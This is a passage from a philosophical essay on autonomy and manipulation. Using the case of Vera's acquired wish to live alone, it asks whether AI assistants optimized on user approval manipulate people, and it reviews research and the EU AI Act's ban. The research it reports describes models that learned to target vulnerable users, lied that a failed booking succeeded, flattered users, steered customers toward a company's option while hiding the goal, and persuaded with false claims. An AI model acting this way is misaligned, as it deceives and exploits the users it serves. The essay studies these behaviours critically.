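The cousin is equally wicked in the first two versions, but Vera's new desire fulfils a plan for her only in the first. If people think she is less autonomous in the first than in the second, the cousin's wickedness can't be the reason. The accident and the leak would show whether any involvement by a person matters. A version with a kind cousin who believed country life would suit Vera could help separate the effect of having a plan from that of having a bad motive. In another version, an AI system could release the same dose through the building's ventilation because it had learned that this raised its score.

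The researchers should ask separately whether the desire is Vera's own, whether she is running her life, whether she is under someone else's control, and whether anyone has wronged her. The first two questions shouldn't mention the cousin. The researchers should also ask participants how clearly Vera is thinking and how easily she could change her mind. If participants think the coffee did more damage than the leak, the stories differ in more than whether another person designed the influence.

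The researchers would need about 325 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for the two villages. Phillips and Shaw had about half that many. After rating the first version, participants could read a second and say whether the difference between the two should matter. Someone who had rated the coffee as worse might decide on reflection that the difference shouldn't matter.

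If people said that Vera was more controlled after the coffee but that her desire was equally her own, they would be distinguishing independence from ownership. If they said that the desire was less her own, that would be a stronger challenge to the no-difference claim, though its defenders could still argue that people are mistaken.

The researchers should also test Ernie against Bernie, because Ernie has no earlier character for Diana to damage. Sripada believes stories like Ernie's don't make people think the person is unfree. If he is right, manipulator-focused views would lose much of their appeal, since they explain Ernie's case and bypassing views can't.

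## Is an optimized AI system more like a designer or more like a natural cause?

Suppose Vera never came across the compound. She sometimes daydreams about the country, and one evening she mentions this to an AI assistant. The assistant warmly congratulates her on knowing what she wants, describes the pleasures of a quiet life and mentions winter only briefly. She chats with it most evenings, and three months later she wants a cottage.

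Nobody at the company that built the assistant wanted her to move or has heard of her, so her desire seems to have an impersonal cause. But the assistant's replies were encouraging because earlier users gave high ratings to encouraging replies, and the company trained it on those ratings. The assistant is an optimized system, meaning one that behaves as it does because that behaviour scored well on a measured target, such as ratings, clicks or changed opinions.

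### How a score selects behaviour

This kind of training repeats three steps. The system produces varied replies, the developer's software scores them (for example, by recording whether users click a thumbs-up button), and a training program adjusts the system to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Imagine that the assistant gives only two kinds of reply to people who are thinking of moving. Candid replies discuss the drawbacks and get a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while encouraging replies get one 70% of the time. At first only 10% of replies are encouraging. If each kind becomes more common in proportion to its score, the odds of an encouraging reply after *n* rounds are:

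(10/90) × (70/60)ⁿ

Encouraging replies make up 34% of the total after 10 rounds, 71% after 20, and 92% after 30. Real training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model and doesn't follow such a neat formula, but it similarly makes high-scoring replies more common. Nobody has to decide that the assistant should encourage people to move. A developer who checked only the average approval rate would see it rise from 61% to 69% and might be pleased.

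Training can also tailor a system's influence to individual users. If encouraging lonely users and being candid with everyone else raises the score, the system may learn to do that. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulative tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others. So the influence on a particular user can be aimed at a result even though no person chose the user, the tactic or the result.

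### Orchids, parasites and sales staff

Natural selection also produces aims without intentions. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, so male wasps try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. Plants that fooled more wasps left more offspring, so the flower looks as it does because of its effect on wasps, though no orchid planned it. The formula for the assistant's replies would also describe the spread of a gene whose carriers leave 70 offspring for every 60 that other plants leave.

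Selection can even shape an influence on what an animal wants. The parasite *Toxoplasma* reproduces sexually only in cats, and infected rats tend to lose their fear of the smell of cats. The usual explanation is that this helps the parasite get into a cat. If a similar parasite made Vera tire of company, its effect on her would help explain why the parasite behaves as it does. The leak at the chemical works is different, because the compound's effect on people doesn't help explain why the valve failed. So only some impersonal causes have something like an aim.

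The assistant differs from the orchid because people chose its score and can change it. In that respect the company resembles an employer who pays sales staff on commission and doesn't ask how they sell. If a salesman frightens a widow into buying a burglar alarm, he intends to frighten her, and his employer gave him a reason to.

But suppose one of the sales staff sighs, without thinking about it, when customers hesitate. The firm keeps whoever sells most and tells recruits to copy them, and after ten years the whole staff sighs and customers buy alarms partly out of guilt. Nobody sighed in order to make customers feel guilty, but the sighing spread because that guilt increased sales. The assistant's encouraging manner developed in a similar way.

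### Can something manipulate without intending to?

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention. Gregory Whitfield's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, begins with "any intentional attempt by an agent", and Renzo's account also requires an intention. If an optimized AI system has no intentions, it manipulates nobody under these definitions, although a person could use it to manipulate someone.

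The company might still be a manipulator. Baron thinks a manipulator must intend to get someone to do something and must show too little concern for her as an agent. A company that wants Vera's thumbs-up and doesn't care how it gets one could meet both conditions.

Other philosophers don't think manipulation requires an intention. Allen Wood thinks that advertising and the free market can manipulate people even though neither has a state of mind. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson worry that accounts like his, which focus on what the influence does to its target, count too many things as manipulation. In their example, Jane has avoided cracks in the pavement ever since she learned a rhyme about them as a child. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, feels anxious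 and wants to avoid it. The mud has given her a false belief and a groundless fear, but it would be odd to say that it manipulated her.

They suggest adding the condition that a behaviour or feature manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence on her or on others like her. The mud fails this condition, because nobody made it look like a crack to frighten people, and it doesn't look that way because it frightened them before. The sighing and the assistant's encouragement both meet it. To count as manipulation, the influence must also be of a bad kind, such as one that makes people reason worse.

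Pepp and colleagues leave open whether the word "manipulation" already has this meaning. Perhaps it doesn't cover machines, and we speak loosely when we apply it to them, much as we say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary. They think the most promising option is to adopt a concept that does cover machines, because it would be more useful. Regulators could then examine an influence and what sustains it, instead of guessing at anyone's state of mind. They could also concentrate on influences that recur, which are more worth preventing than one-off accidents such as streaks of mud.

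In the same collection, Sven Nyholm defends a middle position. He doubts that any current technology has the sophisticated moral agency that we associate with manipulation. But he thinks technologies can treat people in "manipulation-like" ways, just as a robot can behave in an emotion-like way without feeling anything. They can also belong to teams of humans and machines that manipulate people. Because the company designs, monitors, updates and profits from the assistant, the two together may manipulate Vera even if the assistant does most of the influencing. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt give less weight to individual people's plans. They argue that when systems maximize engagement, the resulting manipulation emerges from the whole arrangement and can't be traced to any one person's intentions.

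In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) treats carelessness about revealing reasons as a kind of negligence, in which a manipulator picks a means of influence only because it works. Training on ratings seems to fit this description very well, since a thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased someone, whether or not it informed her. But negligence normally means failing to take care that one ought to take, and it is doubtful that a program has any obligations. It is easier to call the developer negligent for choosing ratings as the training target and not checking what they produced.

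Klenk partly avoids this difficulty by asking what it is to be manipulated rather than what it is to manipulate. He argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not the technology involved has intentions. If Othello had come to suspect his wife because of a bad dream, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. On this view, we need to know whether Vera was entitled to better replies, as she may have been if the company advertised its assistant as an impartial adviser.

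### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) break manipulation by AI into four components, each hard to define or measure, without settling on one definition of manipulation. The table applies their analysis to Vera.

| | Meaning | Vera's assistant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incentive** | Influencing people would raise the system's score in training | Yes, because pleased users give better ratings | A system may never learn to act on an incentive |
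| **Intent** | We can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective | Unclear without tests | Researchers don't agree on how to measure it |
| **Covertness** | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Probably, to some degree | It is unclear which kinds of ignorance matter |
| **Harm** | On one proposal, she would have been better off without the influence | Depends on how country life suits her | We have to decide which changes are bad, and compared with what |

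A system has an incentive to influence someone when its action can affect the score by changing that person. Here, the reply affects Vera's mood, which affects her rating. Manipulative behaviour doesn't require an incentive, because a system with random settings could produce a very manipulative message by chance.

Including intent in the definition is meant to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. Without it, the definition could count a harmful reply that the system gave only once, while trying replies at random. Carroll and colleagues stress that they take no position on whether a system has a mind and that they aren't excusing its designers. One way to look for intent is to change how the user responds. If praise stopped working on Vera and the assistant switched to something else that pleased her, it would seem to be planning.

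Harmful influence is hard to define because many useful systems are supposed to change people. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless if it didn't. So we can't call every influence harmful, and we need some idea of how a person would have changed without the system.

Researchers still disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or depreciating someone's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone without her full awareness to achieve a goal, but adds that AI-generated content may have unintended manipulative effects. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) holds that an AI system manipulates a user if it covertly steers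 her towards an objective hidden from her. A system with no intentions could do that if the score it is optimized for counts as an objective.

### Three assistants, one set of messages

Whatever we call the assistant's influence, we still have to ask how it affects Vera's autonomy. Suppose three assistants send her identical messages. The first assistant's developer scored it on users' ratings. An estate agency had the second scored on how many users book a viewing. Nobody scored the third, and its messages are encouraging only because its training text happened to include many old gardening magazines.

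None of the assistants clearly bypasses Vera's reason. She reads what they write and can reply that she would miss her friends. The praise may still make her overrate the plan, and she may forget to ask about heating. But the same words affect her the same way whichever assistant sends them, so the scoring makes no difference here.

The agency hides its purpose if its assistant seems neutral. The developer of the ratings assistant wants satisfied customers, which is no secret. Vera doesn't know that the assistant has come to give pleasing replies in place of informative ones, but the developer may not know this either. Telling her that she is talking to an AI would not help much, because she still would not know why its replies favor cottages so strongly.

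The assistants differ more in what they would have done if Vera had changed her mind. The magazine assistant would have kept talking about roses. The ratings assistant would probably have agreed that city life suited her after all, because agreement pleases people, so it tracks her approval rather than her desire for a cottage. The agency's assistant might have suggested a cheaper village or reminded her how tired she sounded last week, steering her back towards a set result as Yaffe's robotic tutor does. If the assistant answers every doubt, so that she can't reason her way out of the desire, she has lost a fair chance to revise it. The ratings assistant does less to trap her, though its constant agreement wouldn't help her much in testing the desire.

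### Whose will could it be?

On Garnett's account, Vera is subject to a foreign will only if someone gets her to do something and she would repudiate the intention behind it. There are several candidates for who that someone is.

The developer of the ratings assistant intends Vera to click thumbs-up and keep using the product. At most, then, she is subject to the developer's will in doing those things, and she may not mind. But suppose the developer discovers that the assistant is talking people into moving, and keeps it that way because those people subscribe for longer. The developer is then like the cafeteria manager who reads about nudging and leaves the vegetables where they are. The messages Vera receives stay the same, but the developer now has an intention that she might repudiate.

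The estate agency is a stronger candidate, because it wanted customers to book viewings and had its assistant scored on that, though it may know nothing about the tactics the assistant learned. Garnett's test is whether Vera would repudiate the intention to influence her by particular means, so it doesn't quite fit an agency that may have had no particular means in mind. But she could repudiate an intention to use whatever works, and many people would. She therefore seems to be subject to the agency's will in booking a viewing, just as a customer can be subject to the will of an employer who pays salespeople commission and doesn't ask how they make their sales.

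The will might be the system's own. Some assistants reason in writing before they reply. If one wrote that Vera was lonely and would probably book a viewing if it mentioned friendly neighbours, it would meet Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent. But they deliberately chose a definition that does not refer to minds, and planning alone may not amount to having a will. A chess program plans how to trap its opponent, but few people would say that it subjects her to its will. If a future system had a will in a fuller sense, it could subject Vera to that will, as her cousin does.

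Vera could also be subject to nobody's will. Thousands of strangers clicked thumbs-up on encouraging replies, and each wanted only a pleasant answer. They resemble the villagers who each praised Vera a little for playing alone, except that the villagers hoped to change her. If the developer wanted helpful replies and did not know what the ratings were selecting for, Vera is no more subject to anyone's will than if the magazines were responsible.

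Vera's independence, then, depends partly on what people intended when they chose or kept the score. Selection by a score isn't enough to make the assistant a designer in the way the cousin is. For her ownership of the desire, it matters how the messages affected her thinking and whether she could still change her mind.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Lawmakers can't wait for philosophers to agree about intention. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, and the rule, in Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions:

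1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

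In the EU AI Act, "purposefully" seems to require an intention, but "effect" doesn't seem to. The 2021 proposal for the Act covered only subliminal techniques that a system used "in order to" distort behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later changes broadened the rule to cover cases where nobody intends to manipulate.

The February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* support this reading. The Commission takes "purposefully manipulative" to cover techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. It includes systems that learned to manipulate without any human wanting them to, either from examples in their training data (for which it cites Carroll and colleagues) or by gaming human feedback. The objective may belong to the provider who built the system,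 the deployer who uses it or the system itself.

The guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. The authorities should also consider whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If the provider could have expected some users to follow the advice and took no precautions, the ban applies even though the provider wanted them to be healthy. This is close to the view that the designer's negligence is what counts.

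The ban probably wouldn't apply to Vera's assistant. Moving to a cottage she can afford isn't a significant harm, though losing her savings might be. The Commission also recommends interpreting the ban narrowly because the fines are high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission announced that enforcement of the prohibitions would begin on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). New duties took effect the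 same day, including one to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, but it has added to the prohibitions. A ban on AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The Commission links the rule on manipulation to the Act's "safety logic" of preventing harm from products. Safety law takes a similar approach to the chemical works. An inspector who finds a faulty valve can order the managers to replace it without asking whether anyone wanted Vera to stop liking company.

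## Do AI systems show the features said to undermine autonomy?

Nobody can tell how an assistant like Vera's affects people without testing it. Researchers have run many of these tests, mostly in 2025 and 2026, but few tried to measure autonomy. They usually measured approval, opinions or choices, so we have to work out which of the philosophers' worries each result supports.

### Training on approval

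Williams and Carroll's models learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded manipulation. In another of their tests, a user asks an assistant to book a flight. The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see, and users give the assistant poor ratings if it admits that the booking failed. After training on these ratings, the assistant often lied that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Williams and Carroll then used another model to remove harmful replies from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

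This looks like the cousin who switches from coffee to soup when Vera gives up coffee, but here the training process made the switch, over several rounds and many users. The assistant wasn't watching one person and correcting her whenever she changed her mind, so the result is better evidence of targeting than of tracking. The targeting was also hard to detect. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

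All the users were simulated, and Williams and Carroll designed the vulnerable ones to reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common such users are.

Meta has trained a model on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe predicting which replies users would mark with a heart and rewarding the model for those replies, as well as for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more of them than the version without that reward. Its tone also became more cheerful, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. They also warn that too much weight on hearts can produce repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This confirms that approval can shape a deployed assistant's manner, but a more cheerful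 manner is hardly a threat to autonomy, and the researchers didn't test for targeting.

Approval may also explain less of an assistant's flattery than Vera's story suggests. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, at each stage of training in three small open models. Their three tests gave nine comparisons. In all nine, the model's sycophancy score before developers trained it on people's preferences was at least 92% of its score afterward. That training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

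Most of the flattery seems to have come from the text and example conversations the models learned from earlier. This is compatible with the mathematical argument in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that training on preferences increases sycophancy if flattering replies are overrepresented among those that earn high rewards, which is only sometimes the case. If Vera's assistant resembles these three models, its encouragement may come more from something like the old gardening magazines than from users' ratings. Developers choose the example conversations, but the flattery is accidental unless they choose them to produce it.

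### Assistants with something to sell

A company can also tell its assistant what to sell. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions. They first recorded which of two options a model recommended without any instruction, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. For example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. One model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as the reason.

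Fourteen of the models followed such goals. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception and pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. To test for targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money wasn't an issue. In the nine open models, a sales goal raised the share of replies that exploited the customer's remark by 10.4 percentage points more when the customer was short of money, and by 6.7 points more when the customer was anxious. The models didn't target customers with nobody to talk to more than those with family and friends, and they exploited remarks that showed ignorance less than remarks that showed knowledge.

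Here somebody clearly has a purpose, and the customer would probably reject it if she knew about it. But the customers' messages were scripted, so we can't tell from the study how many real customers would have taken the voucher. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment on real people by Sabour and others. When AI advisers had a hidden objective, the odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

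### Facts, flattery and fear

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that it works mostly through claims about the world, rather than through the emotional pressure or exploitation of personal details we might expect if it bypassed reason. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The models used one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values.

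Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more.

Someone who changes her mind because of evidence is using her reason. But the evidence the models gave was often wrong, and more often when the model was more persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive.

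The participants were therefore a little like Othello, who reasons from the handkerchief to a false conclusion. They could think about each claim, but they had little chance of checking 25 of them in a conversation that averaged about nine minutes. The false claims could mislead them without bypassing their reason. Great persuasive power doesn't show that reason has been bypassed either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and people don't generally think that debaters win by bypassing their listeners' reason.

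Hackenburg and colleagues also tested something close to tracking. In some conversations, a second model compared at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for commercial ones. The system adjusted to what each person had just said, as Yaffe's robotic tutor does, but unlike the captor, it couldn't stop anyone from leaving or from hearing the other side afterwards. In a separate test with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month later. This doesn't show that the opinions were hard to revise, which the study didn't test.

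In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind directly tested Gemini 3 Pro's use of emotional pressure. The 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model or read cards that argued for one side. Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, while others had only a hidden goal. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such a tactic with the instructions and 8.8% without them, but the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's views.

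Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt produced less change than others, while those that maligned other people produced more. These are only correlations, since the model might, for example, have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting. The results also varied by subject. On investments, the model strengthened people's beliefs more often with manipulative instructions than without them.

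*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found a larger role for emotion. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects on people's behaviour, and some effects were still present a week later. So emotional pressure may work in some settings and backfire in others. Even where it works, whether it bypasses reason depends on how "bypassing reason" is defined.

An assistant can also influence people by choosing what they think about. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote a short post with help from a model that favoured one side of an issue. They were more likely to take that side in the post and in a survey afterwards. Even those who spent five minutes on five sentences were affected. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they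 saw. If Vera's assistant never mentions heating, she can assess everything it says and still overlook the main drawback of the cottage.

### Labels and warnings

Knowing that a message came from an AI seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Labels naming an AI or a human author had no significant effect, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

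Earlier results were less uniform. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a disclosure of the chatbot's purpose. Its 1,500 British participants each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide this aim. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict in their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. The table shows what people learned in each experiment and how it affected the AI's influence.

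| | What people learned | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Gallegos and colleagues** | An AI wrote the message | No significant change |
| **Rauchfleisch and Jungherr** | They were talking to an AI | Almost none (opinions moved 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without a label) |
| **Rauchfleisch and Jungherr** | The same, plus the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim | Reduced by about half, to 6.3 points |
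| **Ibrahim and colleagues** | They were talking to an AI | No detectable change |
| **Ibrahim and colleagues** | The chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong | No reliable change, although they trusted it slightly less |

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, at least 98% of participants already knew they were talking to an AI, so labeling it as one gave them no new information. They did not know the chatbot's purpose, and disclosing it cut the chatbot's influence by about half. This is better evidence that secrecy matters than the experiments on ordinary nudges provided. The rest of the chatbot's influence remained even with full disclosure, perhaps because some of the arguments were good, in which case it is no threat to autonomy.

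The disclosure combined several pieces of information, so we can't tell which of them reduced the chatbot's influence. People may have objected to someone planning to influence them, or they may simply have learned that the chatbot was one-sided. Researchers could test this by telling another group that the chatbot favoured the policy because of an accident in its training. If that also halved its influence, people would be discounting the chatbot because it was one-sided, whether or not anyone had intended it to be.

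The warning about flattery is harder to interpret because everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence the warning could have removed. But earlier studies had found that chatbots like this make people less willing to repair a conflict. Participants in the focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reported that they recognised obvious flattery and still felt its pull. Like the baby advertisements that Zaire sees, flattery may not depend on secrecy at all. If Vera knew that her assistant praised everyone's plans, she might trust it less and still want the cottage a little more.

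### Asking an AI who is right

A person can change her view of one policy without changing her values. To find out whether AI changes values, researchers have to study people's conversations with it outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to believe something false, make value judgments that weren't authentically their own, or act against their values.

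Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a user's delusion, for example, made up about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases involving value judgments and those involving actions each made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate cases were more common in personal matters, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk.

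In the cases involving values, users typically asked for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether they should leave a partner. Claude called some partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do, and users rarely pushed back. This doesn't look much like what happened to Sally or Paul. The users asked for these judgments, and a woman who leaves her partner on Claude's advice may be acting on the values she already had and a one-sided description of the relationship. But if she never compares the verdict with what she cares about, she isn't using her chance to reject it.

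Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users, for example, sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In this sample, they found no case of a user adopting a value judgment that wasn't her own.

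That offers limited reassurance, because the method could detect such a change only if the user complained about it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may not complain. Paul wholeheartedly embraced his new love for his daughter, so the method would have missed his case. It would also miss changes that build up over many conversations, much as Plum's build up from a manipulator's slight nudges throughout his life.

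Users' ratings give some reason to worry about training on approval. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The exceptions were those where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. Developers don't have to train on raw ratings, though. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies in training, and on 360 test prompts it did not strongly encourage or discourage risky replies.

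These rates describe one company's assistant a year ago, and the study had no comparison group. We don't know how often people accept one-sided verdicts about their partners from friends, advice columns or horoscopes. We also don't know whether the judgments lasted. The experiments on persuasion followed people for a month at most and measured opinions on topics like taxes and housing policy. None of them tested whether a conversation gave someone a lasting desire, such as Vera's wish to live alone.

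### Pushes that nobody planned

Hardly any of this research compares an optimized influence with an equally strong accidental one. In Google DeepMind's experiments, for instance, the researchers wrote the cards to argue for one side. Jiang and colleagues come closest to such a comparison, because their models sometimes pushed customers towards the less suitable option without being told to. The nine open models did this in 13.9% of replies, compared with 54.1% when a company had openly given them that goal.

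The company's instructions made such pushes much more common, but they didn't necessarily make each one different from a push made without them. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to tell from the conversation alone whether a company's goal lay behind a push. When the company had told the assistant to hide its goal, a program shown one push of each kind would pick out the company's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%, so the two kinds did differ, but a customer reading a single reply would probably miss the differences. An experiment with real customers would be needed to find out whether both kinds of push change what customers want to the same degree.
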